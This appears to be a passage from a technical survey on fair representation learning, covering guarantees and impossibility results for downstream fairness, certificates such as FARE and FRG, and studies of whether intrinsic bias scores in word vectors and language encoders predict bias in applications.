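Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, asked what a data owner can promise about unknown tasks. They defined two properties of a representation:

- It is **α-fair** if the total variation distance between the two groups' vectors is at most $\alpha$.
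- It is **β-discriminative** for a task if the total variation distance between the vectors of truly positive and truly negative people is at least $1 - \beta$.

Small values are better for both. An $\alpha$ of 0 means no probe can tell the groups apart, and a $\beta$ of 0 means some head can predict the task label perfectly. Shen and colleagues proved that if both are 0, every head satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, and their version of calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in each group.

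A simple case shows why predicting the label well helps. Suppose the vectors fully determine the task label and half of each group is positive. The vectors then also determine whether someone is both truly positive and accepted, so the probability of this can differ between the groups by at most $\alpha$. That probability is half the true-positive rate, so the true-positive-rate gap is at most $2\alpha$. This argument fails in the example with the misjudged minority because the bit alone doesn't determine who is truly positive.

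For intermediate values, the researchers calculated the worst possible result over all representations and heads that meet the two conditions. They proved that considering only three-bit representations is enough for error rates. Three bits have eight possible values, and there are four subgroups (positive and negative people in each group), so the problem has 32 unknown probabilities and can be solved with a standard linear program. Their calibration measures require four bits and 64 probabilities.

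They tested the limits on census data, with sex as the protected attribute and predicting high income as the task. They trained the encoder without income labels to reconstruct its input while keeping the two sexes' vectors similar. Their best probe predicted sex with 57.3% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on women and men), which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.146.

| What the measure compares between groups | Guaranteed limit | Measured gap |
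|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions | 0.146 | 0.029 |
| True-positive rate | 1.000 | 0.038 |
| False-positive rate | 0.526 | 0.010 |
| Average of the two error-rate gaps | 0.763 | 0.024 |
| Scores given to positive people | 0.219 | 0.100 |
| Scores given to negative people | 0.365 | 0.104 |
| Average of the two score gaps | 0.292 | 0.102 |

The limit for demographic parity is useful, but the limit of 1 on the true-positive-rate gap is not, because that gap can never exceed 1. The measured gaps were all small, so the encoder probably made this head fairer, though a different head could still have been much less fair. The calibration measures can't reach zero here because they are always at least 0.098, which is half the difference between the shares of women and men who have high incomes.

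The limits were tighter on photographs of simple objects, where the researchers treated the object's colour as the protected attribute. Colour was unrelated to the three tasks, and the encoder could hide it almost completely ($\alpha$ = 0.014). The limit on the true-positive-rate gap was 0.106 for background colour, which the head predicted with 96% balanced accuracy, and 0.336 for shape, which it predicted with 85%. Both measured gaps were below 0.01. So even with almost no group information, the guarantee for error rates depends heavily on how well the representation predicts the task label.

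#### Small minorities

Shen and colleagues conclude that their two properties separate tasks where fairness is guaranteed from tasks where it isn't. They worry less about the second kind because people are unlikely to deploy a head that predicts badly. But the head that misjudged the entire minority was 90% accurate, and many firms would deploy it.

Under their definitions, that bit has an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 0.2. If the minority's share of the population is $m$, the same construction gives a $\beta$ of $2m$. With a minority of 1%, the head is 99% accurate and $\beta$ is only 0.02, yet the true-positive-rate gap is still 1. A small group hardly affects $\beta$ because $\beta$ weights positive and negative labels equally but not the two groups.

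This is consistent with the paper's summary result that each of the seven measures is at most $C$ times the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $C$ depends on the size of the groups and the share of each that is positive. In this example, $C$ must be at least $1/(2m)$, or 50 for a minority of 1%. An auditor who finds that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small still has to check the size of $C$.

### What hiding the group costs

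Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other are truly positive. If the representation contains no group information, any head must accept the same share $q$ of each group. It misclassifies at least $|0.6 - q|$ of the first group and $|q - 0.4|$ of the second, and these add up to at least 0.2 for any $q$. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, so no head can be more than 90% accurate.

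A head can reach 90% accuracy by accepting half of each group. Out of every 100 people in each group, it would reject 10 positive people from the first group and accept 10 negative people from the second.

Zhao and Gordon proved this in general. The shares of truly positive people are the groups' base rates, written $p_0$ and $p_1$, and for any head that uses the representation,

$$\text{err}_0 + \text{err}_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1| - d$$

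In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) compare the result to an uncertainty principle. Allowing some group information relaxes the limit. In the example, setting $d$ to 0.1 raises the accuracy cap from 90% to 95%.

At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the right-hand side, but the inequality doesn't determine which group. Suppose the group with a base rate of 60% makes up 90% of the population. A head that accepts 60% of each group could judge the majority perfectly while getting 20% of the minority wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 98%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the minority's errors. To address this trade-off, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers equal error rates as an alternative goal, since a perfect head achieves them even if the base rates differ.

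Shen and colleagues also give a formula for the trade-off, but it is looser. For equal groups with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, their formula requires $\beta \ge 0.04 - 0.2\alpha$, while the direct argument gives $\beta \ge 0.2 - \alpha$. With no group information, their formula allows a head to be 98% accurate, although no head can exceed 90%. Their formula is a valid lower limit, but anyone using it to plan would underestimate the minimum error by a factor of five.

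#### Why equalized odds can require group information

Equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. A group's acceptance rate is the sum of its accepted positive and accepted negative people. If both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's leaves

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = |p_0 - p_1| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

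This is zero only if the base rates match or the head accepts positive and negative people at the same rate, in which case its decisions are no better than random. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a hypothetical mortgage lender. One-third of its experienced applicants and one-tenth of its young applicants repay on time. The lender could satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds by selecting 30% of each group, taking 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. Bargh and his co-authors recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity.

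The formula also implies that an accurate head with equal error rates requires group information in the representation. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the demographic parity gap is 0.16, so $d$ must be at least 0.16. An auditor who required $d$ to be near zero would rule out such heads, even though they satisfy equalized odds.

#### An experiment on income

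Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict high income from 1994 census records, together with an adversary that tried to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. They varied how much weight the training gave to defeating the adversary. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes.

| Weight on defeating the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Demographic parity gap |
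|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The demographic parity gap fell by 85%, but the difference in error rates barely changed. Zhao and Gordon describe that difference as gradually decreasing, although it rises again in the last row. They attribute the slow change to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules, the two terms that hiding sex cannot reduce.

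The proven minimum for the sum of errors in the last row is about 0.17, less than half of the actual 0.360, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of the task and the training method rather than the unavoidable trade-off. A weight of 5 had already removed most of the gap while adding less than one percentage point to the overall error.

### Who uses the representation, and on whom?

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, argue that the whole project of a representation that is fair for any use is "basically a futile effort". They distinguish three kinds of user, each of whom needs a different promise:

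- **A malicious user** wants to discriminate. The representation is safe only if every possible head is fair.
- **An accuracy-driven user** ignores fairness. It is enough if the most accurate heads are fair.
- **A fairness-driven user** wants a fair and accurate head. It is enough if one exists.

When these users get an extra feature, a malicious user's worst possible head gets worse or stays the same, and a fairness-driven user's best option improves or stays the same. For an accuracy-driven user, the same feature can make decisions fairer when added to one set of features and less fair when added to another.

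Lechner and her co-authors also proved that there are pairs of features where a malicious user can't make unfair decisions with either feature alone but can cause the largest possible unfairness with both. The earlier example, in which two numbers match for every man and differ for every woman, is such a case for demographic parity. An audit of an encoder's vectors therefore doesn't cover decisions a firm makes by combining those vectors with its own records.

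#### A different population

The researchers' result about demographic parity has a short proof. Any head that doesn't give everyone the same decision must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If it treats everyone in one group alike, someone in the other group must get the opposite decision. If it doesn't, that group has both accepted and rejected members, so anyone in the other group gets the opposite decision from some of them. In a population where half the people are like the accepted person and half are like the rejected one, the head accepts all of one group and none of the other, so the gap is 1.

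This doesn't contradict the limit $d$, because $d$ also changes with the population. Auditors who measure $d$ on one set of applicants can't be certain that the same limit holds for another. A similar argument applies to equalized odds, using a population in which the head's mistakes fall mainly on one group. The only exceptions are heads that give everyone the same decision, are always right or are always wrong.

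Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a data set containing 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. But a change in group sizes alone leaves the demographic parity gap the same, since each acceptance rate is calculated within a group. The guarantee fails only if the mix of applicants within at least one group changes. For example, a branch near a university might attract younger applicants from one group but not from the other.

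The proof also allows the population to change without limit, and a smaller change does less damage. If the total variation distance between the old and new applicants is $s_0$ within one group and $s_1$ within the other, the new distance between the groups' vectors is at most

$$d + s_0 + s_1$$

If each group changed by 0.10, an encoder with a $d$ of 0.05 would still guarantee a gap of at most 0.25, by the triangle inequality for distances. This bound is useful only if someone can estimate how much the applicants will change, which a company selling vectors to unknown customers usually can't do.

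#### Two tasks in the same population

Their other main result concerns two tasks on a fixed population. If the groups have different base rates for at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect predictions on the two tasks and guarantee that every head satisfies equalized odds on both.

Suppose a recruiter fills two jobs from the same applicants. For the sales job, 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified. For the accounting job, half of each sex is qualified, and within each sex, being qualified for one job is independent of being qualified for the other. A representation that allows perfect predictions for both jobs must encode who is qualified for each. If the recruiter used the sales classifier to pick accountants, it would accept 60% of the qualified male accountants but only 40% of the qualified female ones, a true-positive-rate gap of 0.2, even though it makes no errors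 when predicting who is qualified for sales.

The proof extends this argument by showing that if each task's perfect head also satisfied equalized odds on the other task, the proportions of people with each combination of labels would be the same in both groups, so the base rates would match too. The theorem applies when the two labels are neither identical nor exact opposites. The printed version fails to exclude opposites. In that case, each task's perfect head gets everyone wrong on the other task, so its error rates are the same in both groups even if the base rates differ.

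A recruiter who wants accuracy would use the accounting head for accountants and make no errors. The theorem therefore concerns people who choose a bad head out of malice or carelessness. It doesn't show that ordinary training on such a representation would lead to unfair decisions.

#### Do the positive and negative results conflict?

Lechner and colleagues explain the apparent conflict with earlier papers by pointing out that those papers evaluated fairness on a known population. Shen and colleagues also assume the population is known, and they describe the two lines of work as complementary. Their limits apply to every head, including a malicious user's, but only while the population stays the same.

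The two-job example is consistent with both papers' results. Its representation predicts each label perfectly, so $\beta$ is 0 for both jobs, but the difference in base rates for sales raises $\alpha$ to 0.2. By the simple argument above, the true-positive-rate gap for accountants is at most 0.4, and the recruiter's misuse of the sales head produces a gap of 0.2. Lechner and colleagues proved that a zero gap cannot be guaranteed here, while Shen and colleagues' method limits the size of the gap.

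The disagreement is therefore mostly about which situation is typical. Lechner and colleagues think it is hard to find a realistic case where the population stays the same across all later uses. A hospital group that applies one encoder to its own patients might come close for a few years, but a company that publishes an encoder for anyone to download does not.

### Certificates from finite data

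Even when the population is fixed, $d$ depends on all of it, and an auditor has only a sample. A guarantee requires an upper bound on $d$, but a probe can miss group information and so underestimate $d$.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how much group information a probe can miss. They trained a face encoder to hide gender and tested it with several kinds of probe. Logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, which would suggest that no head could have a demographic parity gap above about 0.05. But a support vector machine, a more flexible classifier, reached 75.7% on the same vectors, and using its output as a decision gives a gap of about 0.51.

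*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical certificate as a number calculated from a finite sample that, with a stated probability such as 95%, exceeds the demographic parity gap of every possible head. The certificate should hold without assumptions about the data's distribution or the type of head. It should also be less than 1 on real data, since the gap can never exceed 1. The paper found that no earlier method met all these requirements.

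Their solution was to restrict the encoder. FARE uses a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. An auditor can then simply count how many people from each group are in each cell. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train the tree to keep people with different task labels apart while mixing the protected groups within each cell.
2. On data not used to train the tree, count the groups in each cell and calculate an upper confidence limit on how well anyone could guess a person's group from that cell.
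3. Average these limits over the cells, with an allowance for uncertainty about how common each cell is.
4. Convert the result, which is an upper limit on the best probe's balanced accuracy, into a limit on the gap by doubling it and subtracting 1.

The certificate depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose the groups are the same size and 60% of the people in every cell belong to the cell's larger group, so the true limit is 0.20. With 100 people in a cell, the upper 95% confidence limit on that share is about 70%, which gives a certificate of about 0.40. With 10,000 people, the confidence limit is about 61% and the certificate falls to about 0.22. A complete calculation would give somewhat higher numbers because it must also account for other sources of uncertainty.

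On health records with age as the protected attribute, one FARE representation had a certificate of 0.391. A neural network trained on it was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 0.262. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other heads on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below the certificate. Some heads trained only for accuracy were less fair than the original network, so testing only one type of head would have underestimated the risk.

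The certificates were much looser when the researchers reused representations for five new tasks, each predicting a group of medical conditions. For heads with a measured gap of 0.05 or less, the certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. This is partly expected, since a certificate covers the worst head, and an ordinary head for a new task may not use group information. But a company relying on certificates might reject many representations that would have been fair in use.

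Restricting the encoder to a tree also has drawbacks. FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the original data, and the method cannot certify an existing neural encoder whose vectors can take any value.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method for training neural encoders. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data, trains an adversary to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's vectors, and measures the adversary's gap on data not used to train either. If the upper confidence limit on that gap is below the user's threshold, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test more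 encoders on the same data, because one would eventually pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six other methods 20 times on each of three data sets, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. FRG kept the gap below the threshold in at least 90% of runs, including when the new head predicted the protected attribute itself. Several other methods met the threshold on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also kept the gap low, but its certified bounds on the gap were often several times the threshold.

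FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network. If a stronger adversary exists, the guarantee may not hold, and the face experiment shows that this is a realistic possibility. FARE avoids the assumption by counting people in cells, so the choice between the two methods is partly between FARE's looser certificate and FRG's, which depends on the quality of the trained adversary.

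Both methods' guarantees also assume that future people come from the same population as the sample. FRG's guarantee still holds if the labels change, because demographic parity doesn't depend on them, but Luo and colleagues leave changes in people's features or in the protected attribute to future work.

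## Do scores from representations predict bias in applications?

Certificates cover the worst possible head, but many auditors would settle for knowing whether an encoder with a low task-free score usually leads to small gaps when a firm trains an ordinary head on it. To find out, researchers score many encoders, build the same application on each, and check whether encoders with higher scores also have larger gaps.

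Most of these studies appeared between 2020 and 2024 and used word vectors or language encoders that are now several generations old. Their numbers are therefore out of date, but the same questions about method arise with newer encoders.

### How to read a correlation across encoders

The relationship between the score and the gap is usually summarized by a correlation coefficient $r$. It is 1 if the gap rises exactly in a straight line as the score rises, −1 if the gap falls exactly in a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the gaps that a straight-line fit accounts for.

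Even a perfect correlation between association scores and true-positive-rate gaps doesn't show that a low score means a small gap. Suppose five encoders have association scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the heads trained on them have gaps of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18. The correlation is 1, but the encoder with a score of 0 still has a gap of 0.10.

A weaker correlation also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single encoder. With a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in predicting a gap from the score is still 44% of the error without the score.

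Small studies can produce large correlations by chance. These are the smallest correlations that count as significant at the 5% level:

| Number of encoders | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 19 | 0.46 |
| 45 | 0.29 |

A non-significant result is equally ambiguous. With 19 encoders, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from −0.28 to 0.60. This range assumes the encoders are independent, so several versions of one encoder provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

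### Word vectors

In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 recent papers that used WEAT or its sentence version, but knew of none that had checked whether lowering the score reduced bias in applications. They ran that check on word vectors produced by word2vec and fastText.

To get enough data points, the researchers raised and lowered the bias of the vectors using two methods. The first was to remove sentences from the training text. Removing some that matched stereotypes, such as one about a woman who was a talented housekeeper, reduced the bias, and removing some that contradicted stereotypes increased it. The second was to adjust finished vectors by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. After each change, the researchers computed WEAT again, froze the vectors and trained a new system on them.

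One application was coreference resolution, or working out which words in a text refer to the same person. The test, WinoBias, uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A second version replaces "he" with "she", and the gap is the difference in performance between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. The other application was detecting hate speech on Twitter, where the researchers compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women. They measured gaps in precision and in recall (the true-positive rate).

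| Application | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | No correlation | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision, in some conditions | Positive for recall, with one method of changing bias |

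In English hate-speech detection, the recall gap did not correlate with WEAT overall, but there were two opposite trends within the results. The gap tended to rise with WEAT when the researchers adjusted the word vectors after training, and to fall as WEAT rose when they altered the training text.

The unmodified vectors also gave inconsistent results. With fastText, the hate-speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. With both sets of vectors, recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men. The language, task and type of detector were the same, so an auditor could not have used them to predict which group would have the lower precision.

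Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspected that fastText behaved less predictably because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. The vectors for "childish" and "child" share parts, so changing one word affects others. The researchers expected the relationship to be even less clear in later language encoders, which also split words into pieces.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones. The existing Spanish version of WEAT was a literal translation, and most of its nouns for both science and art, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*, are grammatically feminine. This distorted the score, because words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The researchers wrote new lists with both masculine and feminine forms, but they had only one list for each type of bias, so they had fewer data points.

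They concluded that researchers should test applications directly and stop using WEAT to judge whether debiasing works.

### Pretrained language encoders

Language encoders such as BERT soon replaced word vectors in research, and several groups repeated the comparison with these encoders. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) trained five encoders to predict occupations from biographies. The gap between women and men correlated strongly with some task-free scores, including a version of WEAT that uses the tested word's own vector in a sentence, and less with others. With only five encoders, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

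Their comparison of task-free scores with each other is more informative. They scored random sets of ten professions using different template sentences meant to add no meaning of their own. If the templates were neutral, each would rank the sets in roughly the same order. But the scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" were slightly negatively correlated when the researchers used the vector for the whole sentence. The results were more stable when they used the tested word's own vector.

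Such noise matters because it limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. The reliability $\rho$ of a measure is the correlation between two equally good measurements of the same thing. On average,

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{score}} \, \rho_{\text{gap}}}$$

If the task-free score and the task-based gap both have a reliability of 0.5, their measured correlation will be about 0.5 even if the underlying biases are perfectly correlated. A weak correlation can therefore come from noise in either measure or from unrelated biases.

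Task-based measures can be noisy too. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* reports that ten ways of measuring bias in models' outputs ranked ten leading models differently, so no task-free score could closely match all ten rankings.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models, including several sizes of BERT and GPT-2. One of its task-free scores was CEAT, a version of WEAT for encoders that give a word a different vector in each sentence. Another, ILPS, measures how much more probability a model assigns to a word such as "happy" when a sentence mentions a particular group. The paper compared both scores with bias in toxicity detectors, hate-speech detectors and generated text.

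The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only a few were significantly positive. The researchers calculated them from the variance of each model's scores across groups. This variance measures how much a model's treatment of the groups differs but not which group it treats worse, so two measures could correlate even if each showed a different group at a disadvantage.

They also showed that a task-based measure can change easily even when the model stays the same. With GPT-2 and five prompts, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes generated text more varied. The share of passages that a classifier labelled negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

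*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) studied 28 encoders. Its task-free scores measured how often a model assigned a higher likelihood to the stereotypical sentence in a pair than to the non-stereotypical one. It measured bias in applications by the true-positive-rate gap for occupations and by tests of whether a model wrongly treats sentences such as "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" as related.

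They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of encoder pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The nine values ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and two were significant. A value of 0.53 means the measures agreed on about 76% of pairs, and −0.20 means they agreed on 40%. The 28 encoders were seven originals and three debiased versions of each, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated encoders would.

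Kaneko and colleagues then repeated the comparison after fine-tuning, or continuing to train the encoder on the application's data. Only three of the nine correlations improved, and only one was significant. The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to the new data, from which the encoder can learn bias that a score computed before fine-tuning doesn't measure. In the biographies, for example, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 35,412 to 20,720.

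### Were the two scores measuring the same bias?

One WEAT list tests whether male words are closer to mathematics and female words to the arts. WinoBias tests whether a system is more likely to link "he" to a doctor and "she" to a secretary. Both concern gender, but a system could have one stereotype without the other, so a lack of correlation between their scores may only show that they measure different stereotypes.

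Cao and colleagues tested this explanation. CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, so they recomputed it with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words chosen from a dataset of online comments. The correlations changed as follows:

| Bias in the application | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate-speech detector | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
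| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose, and two of the three with sentiment fell, as one would expect if matching the words matters. However, many were still not significant, and the results for generated text rest on only 12 models because the others were unsuitable for writing text. Matching the vocabulary was not enough for gender and race, where the correlation with the toxicity detector's bias stayed close to zero even though the new words came from the data used to test that detector.

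Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, applied the same idea to word vectors. They repeated the English experiments of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with 45 sets of vectors whose bias they had changed by different amounts. For coreference, they took the stereotypically male and female jobs directly from WinoBias. For hate speech, they extracted words that were typical of hateful tweets and of each group's tweets, then removed unsuitable ones by hand. These are the rank correlations with WEAT:

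| Word lists | Coreference gap | Hate-speech gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words taken from the test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The change for coreference is large, but the comparison changed both the vectors and the word list used to score them. Katô and Miyao used an expanded version of each word list to change the bias of the vectors, then scored them with the list itself. The high correlations therefore came from vectors in which they had deliberately moved the words for jobs that appear in the test, while the low correlations came from vectors altered mainly for words about careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same vectors with both kinds of list.

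The experiment shows that moving job words closer to "he" or "she" changes the WEAT score and the coreference system together, but not that the WEAT score would predict differences between vectors that hadn't been altered this way. Katô and Miyao also warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT. When WEAT was zero, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

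They suggest that coreference and hate speech differ because the two applications use individual words differently. A coreference system links "he" to "physician" or "secretary" using associations much like those that WEAT measures. A hate-speech detector classifies a whole tweet, and a tweet that contains a hateful word isn't necessarily hateful.

Their results for hate speech may be slightly more encouraging than they concluded. If words typical of white users' tweets are further from hateful words than words typical of African American users' tweets, a detector should label fewer of the white users' tweets as hateful, which should raise its precision and lower its recall for those tweets. The gender word lists were in the opposite order, so the signs should be reversed. With the extracted lists, all eight WEAT correlations with precision and recall gaps had the predicted sign, although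 only one was significant. Opposite changes in precision and recall partly cancel out in the F1 score, so a near-zero correlation with the F1 gap doesn't rule out an effect.

Test sentences also signal a group more clearly than real text does. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which treats bias tests as a detection problem, reports that a linear probe's ranking score (0.5 is chance) was 1.0 on pairs of test sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. A score based on such pairs could therefore exaggerate how much an association affects an application.

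### The compression score

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) replaces association scores with compression, a measure of the gender information in a model's vectors. Compression is based on Voita and Titov's online coding method. It is the number of bits needed to send everyone's gender labels without the vectors, divided by the number needed with them. A compression of 4 means the vectors shorten the message to a quarter of its original length, so higher values mean gender is easier to extract.

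They fine-tuned an encoder called RoBERTa for occupation prediction and coreference. For each task, they used the original training data and three altered versions, such as one with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They then froze each encoder and trained a new head on the original data. These are the $r^2$ values for compression and CEAT:

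| Task and measure | Head | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, F1 gap | Original | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Coreference, F1 gap | Retrained | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Occupations, total true-positive-rate gap | Original | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Occupations, total true-positive-rate gap | Retrained | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Occupations, sufficiency | Original | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Occupations, sufficiency | Retrained | 0.57 | 0.03 |

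For occupations, compression predicted the bias of a new head better than that of the existing one. Removing biographies to balance the occupations produced a head with little bias by several measures, but compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When the researchers retrained the head on the original data, much of the bias came back. For example, the correlation between the true-positive-rate gaps and women's share of each occupation rose from 0.32 to 0.70. The original head had learned not to use gender information that was still in the vectors. Compression is therefore useful to a company that sells vectors, since its customers will train their own heads.

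The stronger-looking result for coreference depends mainly on a difference between two groups of encoders. Training on the original data gave a compression of 1.98 and an F1 gap of 6.6 points, and training on data without names gave 2.07 and 7.3 points. Adding copies of the training text with the genders swapped gave compressions of about 1.5 and gaps of about 2.4 points, whether or not the names remained. The score therefore detected one effective change to the training data, but this is weak evidence about how well it would rank encoders whose gaps are closer together.

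Compression also measured different things in the two tasks. For occupations, the probe predicted the gender of the person in the biography. For coreference, it predicted whether an occupation was stereotypically male or female, using the same WinoBias sentences that were used to test the application. The coreference version is therefore closer to an association score that uses words from the test data, which makes its high $r^2$ less surprising.

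The score is also hard to interpret on its own. A RoBERTa network with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the 4.12 for the network trained on the original data. The biographies contain names and pronouns, and even an untrained network preserves some of this information. Compression can therefore be high because the input reveals gender, even if the encoder has not learned a stereotype.

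Orgad and Belinkov then tested how much the result depended on the data used to compute compression. They kept the occupation task and its sufficiency gaps but measured compression on WinoBias instead of the biographies. The $r^2$ fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and compression no longer correlated with any of the other bias measures for occupations. They concluded that the data for a task-free score should be closely related to the task. An auditor who doesn't know the task can't follow this advice, but one who expects a certain kind of text, such as biographies, could use similar text.

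### People in the text and people who use the system

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) point out in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that earlier studies measured how systems process text about a group. They focus on how well a system works for users who belong to the group, which they call empirical fairness. By their definition, a fair coreference system is equally accurate on sentences written by women and by men, regardless of whom the sentences describe.

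They illustrate the difference with a population divided into northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Members of each group use another group's name as a negative word, and only southerners use "northern" this way. A classifier trained on everyone's messages learns that "northern" is negative, which is an association bias against northerners.

Suppose each message is a single word and the classifier labels every message correctly. Southerners use "northern" in a quarter of their messages, and northerners never use it. If a developer makes the classifier treat the word as neutral, its accuracy falls to 75% for southerners and stays at 100% for northerners. Removing the bias against northerners has therefore created a difference in accuracy that harms southerners.

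An association would be more likely to affect a group's own members if they used words about their group more often than other people do, or in different ways. Cabello and colleagues cite evidence that outsiders often use such words more than members do. For example, Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican party more than Republicans did, and the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user of Chinese social media was a young woman. Cabello and colleagues acknowledge that reclaimed slurs are an exception, because members of a group use them differently from outsiders.

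They also computed three association scores for gender and occupations in 13 language encoders, then measured how well each encoder's guesses for a missing word matched the answers that women and men had given. They reported only the signs of the correlations, but we can calculate the sizes from the scores they published for each encoder. If we ignore whether a score leans towards men or women, five of the six correlations are between −0.15 and 0.19.

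The sixth correlation is 0.61, between a version of WEAT that uses an encoder's early layers and a measure that gives partial credit when people's answer is not the encoder's first guess. It would be statistically significant on its own, but one such result among six isn't strong evidence. The thought experiment proves that the two kinds of bias can be independent, but 13 encoders are too few to show that they usually are.

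### Encoders for images and text

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) applied 26 association tests to 131 versions of CLIP. They measured downstream performance as accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the scores predict bias in those tasks.

More accurate models had stronger versions of some associations, including harmless ones, which is a problem for studies that try to show that scores from representations predict bias in applications. Accuracy correlated at 0.56 with associating flowers, rather than insects, with pleasantness, and at 0.78 with a similar association for musical instruments rather than weapons. For gender, the correlations were −0.51 and −0.27 in two settings, so more accurate models associated men more strongly with pleasantness.

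Accuracy can also affect the gaps in an application, as it may have with the speech encoders that Herron and colleagues tested. If researchers compare encoders that differ in accuracy, the score and the gap may correlate only because both depend on accuracy. Comparing encoders of similar accuracy would reduce this problem. The choice of training data could also make the score and the gap correlate, because it was the strongest predictor of the association scores in Ghate and colleagues' study.

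*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares association scores directly with bias in an application. It uses CLIP and BLIP-2, a similar model, to find images that match a text and texts that match an image. Neither task requires training a head or fine-tuning the encoder, so no new training data can add bias.

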